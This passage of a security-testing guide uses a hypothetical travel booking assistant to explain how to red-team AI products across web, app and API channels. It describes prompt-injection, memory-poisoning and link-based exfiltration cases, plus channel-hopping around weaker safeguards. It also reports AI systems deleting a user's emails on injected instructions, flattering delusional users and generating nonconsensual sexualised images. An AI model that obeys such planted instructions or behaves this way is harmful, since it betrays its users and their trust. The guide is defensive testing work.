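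Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered them, but it says a single request could have rewritten the assistant's guardrails without changing the program's code, so an attacker wouldn't have needed a jailbreak.

In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey acknowledged a vulnerability, which it fixed within hours. It said an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. That finding doesn't cover employees' data, so it doesn't rule out CodeWall's claim that its agent read individual employees' search histories.

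*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by someone who had no part in the test, calls the route plausible but the scale unproven. CodeWall published no evidence for its totals and didn't clearly separate data it could have reached from data it read. But CodeWall's founder told the trade publication The Stack that McKinsey's staff had corrected the account before publication, which, if true, makes gross errors less likely.

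In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, written for Promptfoo, D'Angelo argues that the way into Lilli was an ordinary software fault and that the AI part increased the possible damage. Nobody had to trick the model. The founder also told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the fault for more than two years. An automated scan is therefore not enough. D'Angelo recommends looking specifically for code that builds database commands out of field names, and for prompts stored as editable data.

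The travel company should call every endpoint in its inventory without a key, with an expired key and with a valid key that lacks the necessary permission. This includes endpoints missing from its documentation, such as the one that last year's mobile app still uses. It should also find out which accounts can change the system prompt and whether it records those changes.

A valid key can give access to records that its holder should not see. This flaw, called broken object-level authorisation, occurs when an application takes a record's number and returns the record without checking that the caller may see it. To test for it, the team makes a booking through one agency and requests it with another agency's key. It should repeat the test with conversation numbers and uploaded tickets.

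If the assistant searches a collection of documents before it answers, the search needs the same test. OWASP advises querying the search system directly with different users' credentials. A search that returns another customer's itinerary fails the test even if the model doesn't use it, because the model has already received private data that the user isn't allowed to see.

### Testing the refund tool without the model

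Suppose the system prompt contains the rule "refund only bookings that belong to this customer", and the refund code relies on the model to obey it. If attempts to break the rule through the chat page succeed one time in 200, a tester who makes 100 attempts has about a 61% chance of seeing no wrongful refund, and might conclude that the permission check works when no check exists.

OWASP advises testing permission checks without the model. The tester writes the tool request that the model would have produced and sends it straight to the code that should check permissions. If the check is missing, the first unauthorized request succeeds. OWASP adds that a control that exists only in a system prompt isn't enforced against prompt injection.

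The team can do this on a test copy with two invented customers, Ana and Ben. All but one of the requests below come from Ana's session.

| Request sent to the refund code | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Ana's refundable booking | One refund |
| The same request again | No second refund |
| Ana's non-refundable booking | Refusal |
| Ana's booking, for more than she paid | Refusal |
| Ben's booking | Refusal, with no details of his trip |
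| Ben's booking, with Ben's customer number in the request | Refusal |
| Ana's refundable booking, but with no session token | Refusal |

The test starts with the permitted refund because OWASP recommends confirming that controls work normally before attacking them. Otherwise, a broken tool that refuses everyone would pass nearly the whole test.

The request with Ben's customer number catches an easy mistake, which is to let the model fill in the customer number that the code compares with the one on the booking. An attacker who persuades the model to write Ben's number will then pass the check on Ben's booking. The code has to take the customer's identity from the session token, which the model can't change. On the partner API, it has to take the agency's identity from the key, and the team should run similar requests there.

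Direct tests can't find every wrongful refund. A hotel description might contain hidden instructions to cancel the reader's trip, and the model might follow them while Ana is comparing hotels. The refund code would check her session, booking and refundable fare and correctly determine that she is entitled to a refund, even though she never asked for one. To find this fault, the team would have to plant such instructions in a hotel description and let the assistant retrieve it with all the usual filters running. The company could prevent the loss by having its own code ask Ana to confirm any cancellation.

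## What the web interface adds to the risk

A customer on the chat page can change far fewer settings than a program calling an API, but the page has features that the partner API leaves to the agencies' software. It accepts file uploads, saves old conversations, opens from links in emails and displays pictures. The customer may also be signed in to her email and her bank in the same browser.

These conveniences make honest customers likely victims. On the partner API, the team worries mostly about what the caller might do, but on the page it also has to worry about an outsider getting the assistant to act on a customer's behalf, as in the example of Ana's cancelled trip.

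### Uploads, memory and custom instructions

The booking assistant accepts photographs and PDFs of tickets, and customers may upload files that someone else made. A stranger could email a customer an "updated itinerary" that contains new instructions for the model in white text on a white background. The program that opens the file can also have flaws, like the outdated component in Microsoft's video application. Files can leak if the company stores them at web addresses that open without a login.

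To test uploads, the team hides a harmless instruction in a file, such as one to add a particular word to the reply, and checks whether the word appears. It should repeat this for every file type the page accepts, because the application may use different code to extract text from PDFs and from photographs. It should also try to open the web address of an uploaded ticket without logging in.

An assistant's memory is a set of notes that it keeps about a user and adds to later conversations, for instance that she prefers aisle seats. An attack that reaches the memory outlasts the conversation. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), a report from a data-security company, describes such an attack on Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot Personal. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and had Copilot summarise it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and also wrote the researchers'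 text into the user's memory. Changing the password or logging out didn't remove the text, so the user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it.

A hotel owner could write a description that makes a travel assistant save a false preference for his hotel in a customer's notes, and the assistant could then favour the hotel in its recommendations for months. A tester who reads only the first reply will miss this. She has to let the assistant read such a description, start a new conversation, and then check both the saved notes and the next recommendation. The company could allow only the customer's own messages to create notes, and show the customer each new note.

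Stored conversations contain names, dates and destinations, so they need protection even if the application has no memory feature. If customers can share a conversation by link, the team should check that the link reveals nothing else from the account and stops working when the customer withdraws it.

Custom instructions are preferences that a customer writes once and the server adds to every conversation. An input filter that reads only chat messages will miss them. The team can test this by taking a chat message that the filter blocks and entering it as a custom instruction. Somebody using another person's unlocked computer could also leave instructions behind, so the interface should make them easy to see and delete.

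### Links that open a chat with text filled in

Many assistants let a link open the chat page with a question already in the box. The travel company might put such a link in its newsletter. An attacker can write the same kind of link with different text. The address is the company's, so a customer who checks it before clicking will find nothing wrong.

Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal that needed one click on such a link. The text in the link ran in the victim's signed-in session and got Copilot to fetch a web address containing facts about the user, which sent those facts to the attacker's server in an ordinary page request. Copilot's safeguard removed private data from such addresses, but only on the first request. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*, reported the disclosure on 14 January.

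The attacker's server could answer each request with new instructions, so the original link didn't show what the attacker would ask for later. The exchange continued even if the user closed the tab. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and Varonis says it didn't affect customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But in June the same researchers reported a similar attack, SearchLeak, on Copilot's enterprise search.

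CoSnitch also began with a link. Varonis had described the Reprompt text as running as soon as the page loaded. In August it explained that the ordinary link only fills in the box, and that a second, undocumented setting made the text run without a keypress. The researchers learned of that setting from Copilot's explanation of why a link couldn't run on its own. Once running, the text could make Copilot search the user's connected accounts, including Gmail and Google Drive. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

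Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. The company knows of no real attack that used it. The United Nations University (UNU) gives CoSnitch's severity score as 8.8 out of 10. These accounts come from Varonis, which sells software for monitoring this kind of access, but Microsoft's patches are good evidence that the flaws existed.

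The travel company's team should test whether a link can send a message before the customer presses a key, and whether the page shows her all of the text, however long it is. It should also try old and undocumented link settings, and repeat the same harmless request to see whether each safeguard still works the second time. A safer design puts only a hotel's ID number in the link and has the server write the question, so that an attacker can't use the link to insert text.

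### Pictures and links in the reply

A browser displays a picture by requesting it from the picture's address. If an attacker gets the model to write a picture address that points to the attacker's server, the address can include a customer's travel dates, and the browser will send them there without a click. The customer may notice only a broken picture. An ordinary link can carry data in the same way, but the customer has to click it.

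In Reprompt, Copilot's own fetching tool sent the data out, so blocking unknown images in the page wouldn't have stopped the leak. The team has to run separate tests for what the browser loads and what the assistant fetches. For both, it can set up its own server, try to get the assistant to use an image or page from there, and check the server's logs for a visit. Invented customer data is enough for these tests.

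The page may also have a flaw known as cross-site scripting, where it runs a script in the model's reply instead of displaying it as text. The script then has the same access as the customer's session. To test for this, the tester uses a harmless piece of formatting code and checks whether the page displays the code as text or applies the formatting. She should repeat the test with a hotel description and an uploaded file's name, because different code may display them.

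### Browsing and signing in to other sites

If the travel company's assistant changed seats on an airline's website for a customer, it would read pages written by strangers while acting in the customer's account. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that browsing adds to the risk of prompt injection because every page, advertisement and embedded document may contain malicious instructions, and because an assistant that can click, download and fill in forms gives an attacker more actions to exploit.

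Signing in increases the possible damage. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs about Anthropic's Chrome extension. The extension stays logged in, so it has continuing access to services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity.

Anthropic tested its Chrome extension for Claude before offering it to 1,000 users in August 2025. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without mitigations, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer said that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The mitigations included new system prompts, a ban on some categories of website, such as financial services, and early versions of classifiers that look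 for suspicious instructions. With them, the success rate fell to 11.2%.

All of these tests ran in autonomous mode, in which the extension asks for fewer confirmations. In ordinary mode, it asks before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. The 11.2% therefore doesn't reflect any protection from those confirmations, which depends on whether people read them. The travel company can test its own confirmation page by running an attack that changes the flight or the price, and checking that the page shows what the code is about to do.

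Anthropic also reported that the attack success rate fell from 35.7% to zero on a "challenge" set of four browser-specific attack types. These attacks put instructions in places that an assistant reads but a person would probably overlook, such as hidden form fields, the text of a web address or the title of a tab. The malicious email was visible on an ordinary page, so it belonged to the general tests, where roughly one attack in nine still succeeded.

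By November, Anthropic was testing the extension with another attacker, an automated one that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards from the August launch had roughly halved the attack success rate in the August tests, but they reduced the new attacker's rate against the model Sonnet 4 only from 13.8% to 10.7%. A difference in models may explain part of this gap, since the August post doesn't name the one it tested, but the attacks had changed too. Improved safeguards lowered the rate to 2.0% against Sonnet 4 and 1.4% against the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic still called a rate of 1% a meaningful risk.

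### Rates by surface

Anthropic uses "surface" for the setting in which a model works, such as a coding tool, a whole computer screen or a browser. It publishes separate injection rates for each surface in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, for models with extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before acting. Each cell shows the rate without additional safeguards, then the rate with them.

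| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |

Each figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, not the chance that an attacker's first attempt works. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser. In coding and computer use, the additional safeguards were probes, which are filters that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser, the additional safeguard was "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

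A good result on one surface is weak evidence of safety on another. Mythos 5 was slightly harder to attack than Opus 5 in coding, but without safeguards it was about eight times as easy to attack in the browser. The same setting can also have opposite effects on two surfaces. Turning off extended thinking raised Opus 4.8's attack success rate from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but lowered it from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser. If the travel company chose a model for its coding score and then let it browse, the model could be much easier to attack than the company expected.

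The press figures are mostly accurate but leave out conditions. The 31.5% that VentureBeat took from the Opus 4.8 card in May matches the later table. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is true only with auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of those scenarios with extended thinking and in 15 without it.

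The test also left out probes without auto mode, a configuration that many people use. Anthropic ran the browser tests in Claude Cowork, which always has probes, even when auto mode is off, but the card gives browser rates only for the bare model and for the strongest safeguards. Auto mode is part of Anthropic's own products, so the travel company shouldn't expect to get it by calling Opus 5 through an API. Until the company has tested its own safeguards, 3.70% is the more relevant figure for its browsing assistant.

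For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment and a 17.8% success rate for a single attempt through a graphical screen, again from Anthropic's card. The table leaves these figures out because they may not be comparable with the later ones. If they were included, the rate for computer use would fall steadily from 17.8% to 7.14% and 0.54%, but the rate for coding would rise from zero to 7.03% and then drop to 0.56%. It is hard to believe that Opus 4.8 was so much worse than the older Opus 4.6, and a stronger attacker or harder scenarios would explain the rise at least as well.

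Even within the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested each surface with a different attacker. For coding, an automated attacker practised on an earlier set of models in 40 scenarios, and Anthropic then used it against the newer models. If Opus 4.8 was in the earlier set, which the card doesn't specify, part of its high rate comes from attacks designed for it. For computer use, the attacker practised directly on the 14 test cases. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks. Coding and computer use therefore had separate scenarios and differently trained attackers, at least in the Opus 5 card, although VentureBeat described the two Opus 4.6 results as the same attack in two places.

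The security company Gray Swan, with government institutes and several AI developers, built a shared benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which makes it easier to compare models. According to Anthropic, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards, but it tested the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. It also warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because that model was included in the competition that produced the attacks.

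Later models haven't removed the differences between surfaces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), from October, reports that Haiku 5.5, the kind of cheap, fast model a travel company might well choose, largely matched Anthropic's larger models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

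### Ordinary web flaws combined with attacks on the model

All these rates measure whether a model follows hostile instructions. A web product can also have ordinary software faults, which an attacker can combine with hostile instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user.

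OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied the product before its release and attacked it afterwards. The team found two new security vulnerabilities, but at first it thought they were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which uses hostile content to take control of an agent's actions. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during the session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

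OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. It doesn't say how many attempts the 50% is based on, so the exact rate deserves little weight. How CAISI found the attack is more instructive than the rate, because a tester who knew only web security might have reported the two faults as harmless, and one who only wrote prompts might never have found them. In the same post, OpenAI mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute found configuration faults in OpenAI's products, also by testing the complete system.

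ShadowPrompt, a second case, was a vulnerability in Anthropic's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Koi Security, which found the vulnerability and sells tools for checking browser extensions, the extension accepted prompts from any page on a subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain hosted a CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs, from another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and a cross-site scripting flaw in it let outsiders run code on that subdomain.

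A hostile website could invisibly load that old page and use it to send Claude a prompt. The victim only had to visit the website. Claude received the prompt as if she had typed it, and could then read her files or send emails in her name.

The rates in the table would not have predicted this, because those tests put hostile instructions in material that the model reads while it works, and the probes inspect that material. In ShadowPrompt, the instructions arrived as the user's own request. A well-trained model might still refuse an obviously harmful request, but it has no reason to refuse to search the user's email when she appears to be asking. The code that decides which pages may send a prompt has to provide the protection.

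Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and, 20 days after receiving it, released a version of the extension that accepted prompts only from claude.ai itself. People with older versions remained exposed, so Anthropic reopened the report. Koi Security then contacted Arkose Labs, which fixed its page on 19 February, about eight weeks after the first report.

The travel company's website probably has similar arrangements, such as a payment form from one supplier, a CAPTCHA from another, and perhaps an old campaign page that a marketing agency still runs on a subdomain. The team should list every page from which the chat accepts messages, then try to send one from a page that isn't on the list. It should also look for old versions of outside components that are still online. If the web specialist finds a fault that seems harmless, she should show it to whoever is testing the model before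 the team gives it a low priority, because the assistant may be able to reach something that an outsider can't.

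## One model, different safeguards on different channels

Suppose the booking assistant refuses, on the chat page, to say when another customer is travelling. Instead of writing cleverer prompts, the attacker could send the same question through last year's mobile app, which still calls an older endpoint. If nobody added the newest output filter to that endpoint, he may get the dates on his first attempt.

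### Why the weakest channel matters most

Differences in safeguards are the main reason to test every channel. An attacker who can use several channels will succeed at least as often as on the weakest one, however well the company protects the others. If an attack works 1% of the time on the chat page and 30% of the time in an old app, anyone with access to both has at least a 30% chance of success. Cutting the chat page's rate to 0.1% would hardly change that.

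The weakest channel depends on the user and the harm. A badly protected channel is dangerous when the people who would misuse it can reach it and get what they want there. The partner API may be easier to attack than the web page, but a stranger can't use it without a key. A staging server with no guardrails wouldn't reveal any real customer's travel dates if it held only invented customer records.

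Some developers deliberately loosen the safeguards on one channel. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's newest model. Fable 5.2, which is broadly available, blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, but organisations have to apply for it, so the protection depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants.

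A third route is Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Companies with a Claude Enterprise account can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the vetting programme for cybersecurity. That may be safe if the product can only scan code, so a red team would want to check whether a customer could get it to do anything else.

The weakest-channel argument applies to people who go looking for a way in. A customer in distress who gets a harmful answer on the chat page hasn't compared the channels, and a safer mobile app doesn't help her. To assess the harm to people who aren't attacking the application, the company needs to know how each channel behaves and how many people use it.

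### When several channels can share a test

An engineer at the travel company might object that this is repetitive. Suppose the chat page, the mobile app and the hotel chain's widget all send messages to one server, which adds the same system prompt, calls the same model and applies the same filters. Sending 2,000 attacks through each would then run nearly the same experiment three times, and the team would learn more from 4,000 new attacks on one channel.

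The engineer is right if four conditions hold:

- Every message passes through the shared guardrails, with no older endpoint that goes around them.
- The settings really are the same, including the model version, the system prompt and the filter thresholds.
- Messages arrive in the same form. An app that accepts photographs gives the model material that a text-only widget doesn't.
- The assistant has the same tools and permissions on each channel.

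The team has to test separately whatever the channels don't share, such as how the page displays a reply or how the app stores a session token. The shared part needs only a small paired test, which sends the same messages through two channels so that the team can attribute differences in the results to the channel. Thirty messages might be enough: some that each guardrail blocked on the chat page, some that got through, and a few harmless requests.

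The server's logs are better evidence here than the replies. A model may refuse an attack on one try and comply on the next, so one different reply is weak evidence that the safeguards differ. The logs can show whether the input filter examined the message and which version of the system prompt the server added. If the logs have no filter entry for the app, the channels don't share that guardrail, even if all thirty replies look the same.

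The objection is much weaker for the partner API, which has its own request format and permission checks. If the server builds the same request for both channels, the team could reuse its results on the base model's behaviour, but it would still need to attack the API's own controls. The team also can't rely on any conclusion about shared guardrails after somebody changes a setting on one channel.

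### Claude with and without a system prompt

A system prompt is a guardrail that is easy to leave off one channel, since it is only text that a server adds. For its July 2026 system card, Anthropic measured the difference between Opus 5 through the API without a system prompt and Opus 5 set up as on claude.ai, its chat website, with a nearly final version of the site's prompt.

The single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. For the longer conversations, Anthropic's experts described a user's persona, goal and tactics, and another Claude model played that user and tried to steer Opus 5 towards a harmful answer.

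| Test of Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful single requests: harmless replies | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Acceptable single requests: refusals | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Single requests suggesting an eating disorder: harmless replies | 96.89% | 99.67% |
| Conversations on child safety: appropriate throughout | 86% | 99% |
| Conversations on suicide and self-harm: appropriate throughout | 69% | 90% |
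| Conversations on elections: appropriate throughout | 91% | 91% |

In the first row, the share of harmful replies fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, a relative drop of about 60%. But Opus 5 refused acceptable requests about five times as often, though it still refused fewer than one in 200.

The gains in conversations were much larger for child safety and self-harm. Through the API, Opus 5 sometimes accepted an innocent explanation for a worrying request about children and gave more detail than it should have. In conversations about self-harm, its replies tended to be too long and too detailed. Anthropic had added instructions to the claude.ai prompt to address these problems, such as not to name methods of suicide and to keep replies short where appropriate. The election score didn't change, so a system prompt won't necessarily help equally with every problem.

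Some of the difference between the API and claude.ai figures may come from extended thinking. The API figures combine runs with and without it, while claude.ai offers Opus 5 only with it. Anthropic also left out the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production, so neither column shows the rate a customer would encounter.

Models can also rank differently on the API and on claude.ai. On harmful single requests through the API, Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% and Sonnet 5 scored 96.65%. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 led with 99.20% to Opus 4.8's 98.79%. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error. A company that chose its model from the API scores alone could pick the one that does worse once a good system prompt is in place.

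The improvement appeared again in September. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and conversations.

The travel company calls the API, so it starts with the safeguards in the left-hand column. Its assistant is meant to discuss only travel, but a customer who cancels a trip after a death in the family may write that she doesn't want to go on. Anthropic encourages developers to add safeguards comparable to its own for users who may be in distress. If the company writes instructions for handling such messages on the chat page, it should check that its server also adds them to messages from the partner API.

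Instructions that protect one model may protect another much less. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reports that SPLX, an AI security start-up, attacked GPT-5 with more than 1,000 hostile prompts just after the model's release in August 2025. SPLX tested GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o with no system prompt, a basic one and a "hardened" one written to resist attacks. With the hardened prompt, GPT-4o scored 97% for safety and GPT-5 only 55%, according to United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*.

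SPLX is an AI security company, so it benefits when a famous new model does badly. Its scores also depend on the attacks it chose. But the test gives a good reason not to assume that the old system prompt will work as well when one channel moves to a newer model.

### Neither interface is always safer

The chat page was the safer way in for Claude, but *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) found that this is not always so. The study attacked four companies' chatbots in May and June. One language model conducted every attack, starting with an innocent question and working towards a harmful one over up to 20 turns. Another judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The harms came from a Canadian bill on online safety and included incitement to violence and the bullying of children.

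Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 62% of the time through the API and 38% through its web page. For Google's Gemini, the figures were 62% and 67%. For Claude, 2% of attacks on the small Haiku model succeeded through the API, while on its website the rate was 10% in English and 3% in French. Each channel was tested with about 60 attacks, so the small differences for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance.

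The large difference for ChatGPT probably isn't due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the web page mostly gave them a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, and sometimes the flagship GPT-5.5. They also reached the API through a broker, whose service may differ from OpenAI's own. The page's extra guardrails may have stopped the attacks, or the other models may have been more resistant to them. A company that wants to make its API as safe as its web page needs to find out which, because adding a filter won't help much if the model made the difference.

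ChatGPT's average also hides one harm that the web page did not protect against. All six attempts to get help making intimate images of someone without consent succeeded through the API, as did all six through the web page. Six attempts per channel is a very small sample, but the result is a good reason to compare channels for each harm separately.

Only 5% of attacks on Meta AI, which had no public API at the time, succeeded. Its filter stopped 87% of the conversations, mostly at the harmless opening question. That is effective against this attack, but a travel company that blocked so many harmless questions would soon get complaints from customers.

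The interfaces also behave differently in ordinary use. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions, seconds apart, to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and the chatbot interface. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The questions tested general knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, and none was a jailbreak, so the results don't show which interface is easier to attack.

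The researchers tried to make the API behave like the web page by adding publicly circulating system prompts and varying the temperature and reasoning effort. These changes sometimes altered the answers but didn't reliably remove the difference between the two interfaces. The public prompts may have been out of date, and the researchers couldn't be certain that both interfaces used the same version of a model.

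The travel company is in a better position with its own assistant because it can look up the exact prompt and model version. It could build a close copy of the chat page's server-side behaviour and attack that. But it should check the copy against the real page before relying on it, because a layer nobody remembered may be changing the replies.

### The argument over GPT-5 and self-harm

This difference was central to a well-known dispute. On 14 October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. Quinn explains in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH's researchers sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse.

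Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of the prompts and GPT-4o to 52. One prompt asked for a fictional suicide note addressed to the user's parents, which GPT-5 wrote and GPT-4o refused to write.

OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API and not ChatGPT, which has further guardrails. It added that the study didn't reflect recent changes, including an early October update to GPT-5 that made it better at recognising distress, the routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls.

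The model, as CCDH's researchers accessed it, gave harmful answers to about half of these prompts. Products built on the API might have given their users similar answers unless the developers had added safeguards. The evidence that GPT-5 was worse than its predecessor is weaker. If the two models were equally safe and their answers were independent samples, a gap of 11 or more would still appear about 15% of the time.

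OpenAI's reply establishes that the study didn't measure what a teenager would have seen in ChatGPT, though some coverage suggested it did. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised the report as being about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT", and Landymore wrote that the research was on a version of ChatGPT.

But the reply doesn't show that ChatGPT was safe. The reported statement includes no result for the same 120 prompts on the web page, and changes made in October couldn't have protected anyone who used ChatGPT in the weeks after GPT-5's release in August. Either side could have largely settled the question by sending the same prompts through both channels in the same week.

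In early October 2025, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the API to study whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). A language model played a user with such beliefs, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies. For the API, the team chose the two models that OpenAI says correspond to the ones in ChatGPT. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and interface.

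GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. Its rate of harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, was nearly twice as high through the API. In ChatGPT, it suggested outside help 40 times as often. This fits OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT has protections the API lacks. But GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API, so developers can't assume that the extra layers in a chat product make every model safer.

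The team also compared its API results with those of an earlier project that had put the same 14 opening prompts to the same GPT-5 endpoint in mid-August. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user. By October, helpful behaviour was far more common, although the endpoint's name hadn't changed. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's updates mattered. But because the change appeared on the API, which is the channel CCDH had tested, CCDH's figures may also be out of date for that channel.

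Neither the small sample of fourteen conversations nor the only moderate agreement between the two human graders seems likely to explain such a large reversal. The travel company should therefore record the date beside every test result, as it does in its inventory. Where the provider offers a fixed version of a model, the company should use that rather than a name that always points to the latest version.

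### Grok's image editor in January 2026

Outsiders couldn't see which protections OpenAI applied where in the GPT-5 dispute, but they could compare the channels for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, by trying them. At the start of 2026, people could reach Grok's image editor in at least four ways. On the social network X, which xAI also owned, they could write a public reply to the @grok account or press an edit button on a picture. They could also use the separate Grok app or Grok.com.

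The edit button launched in late December 2025. In the following days, large numbers of people had Grok alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Many of these requests were public replies to @grok, so the results appeared under the victims' own posts.

On 9 January, @grok began telling people that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The Verge reported the same day that the restriction applied only to the replies. People could still edit pictures without paying through the edit button, the app and the website. Even in the replies, subscribers could make the same pictures as before, because the restriction did not limit what a picture could show.

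On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. Unlike the earlier restriction, these measures dealt with content, but the announcement again concerned Grok on X.

Wired reported the next day that its reporters could still remove clothing from people in photographs on Grok.com with free accounts. Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, could still produce nudity there that was blocked in Grok on X. The Guardian then used the separate app to turn photographs of clothed women into short videos of them undressing, and was able to post the result on X, the site the new rule was meant to protect.

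By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January and, two days later, ordered it to stop the creation and distribution of such images. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January.

The channel also mattered legally. In early February, Ofcom said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images because of the way Britain's Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. At about the same time, Reuters reported that the public @grok account was producing fewer sexualised pictures, but that the chatbot still made them for the agency's reporters, even when they said the people shown had not consented.

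These reports don't show how xAI had arranged its software. The four routes may have used different models, or the same model with a filter on only some routes. Without knowing the arrangement, a tester with a list of the routes and a photograph of a consenting colleague could have tried the same edit on each route before either announcement.

The travel company can make it a rule to test each fix on every channel. Suppose a tester gets another customer's travel dates from the chat page, and an engineer adds a filter that stops the attack there. Before anyone marks the fault as fixed, the tester sends the same attack through the old mobile app, the hotel chain's widget, the partner API and the staff connector. If it still works on any of them, the engineer should move the filter to a point on the server that all the channels share, or switch off the vulnerable channel until it has the same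 protection.

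## Choosing how to test each interface

Checking a fix on five channels takes a few minutes if a program can send the attack to all of them, and much longer if somebody has to type it into each. But a program isn't always enough, because one that calls an endpoint never loads the page that a customer sees.

Microsoft's guide recommends testing the base model through an API endpoint and the application through a user interface. It also advises testers to use the production interface as far as possible, which brings the test closest to real customer use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, based on OpenAI's work with outside experts. API access lets testers run programs against a model, while a product interface leads them to behave more like its users. OpenAI has also used feedback platforms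 that show several answers to one prompt side by side, making them easier to compare.

The endpoint Microsoft refers to belongs to the provider, so testing it skips every guardrail the travel company has built and can't replace testing the partner API. Microsoft's preference for a user interface also seems to leave out products sold as an API, but the reason behind it still applies. Partner agencies use the assistant through their software, so the realistic test is a program that calls the live partner API with an agency's key.

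The travel company could therefore test every channel at least once the way an attacker would use it, and use the faster methods only for guardrails that several channels share.

### Four stages of access

The result also depends on how much of the product exists when testing begins. Ahmad and colleagues describe four stages.

| What testers can use | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
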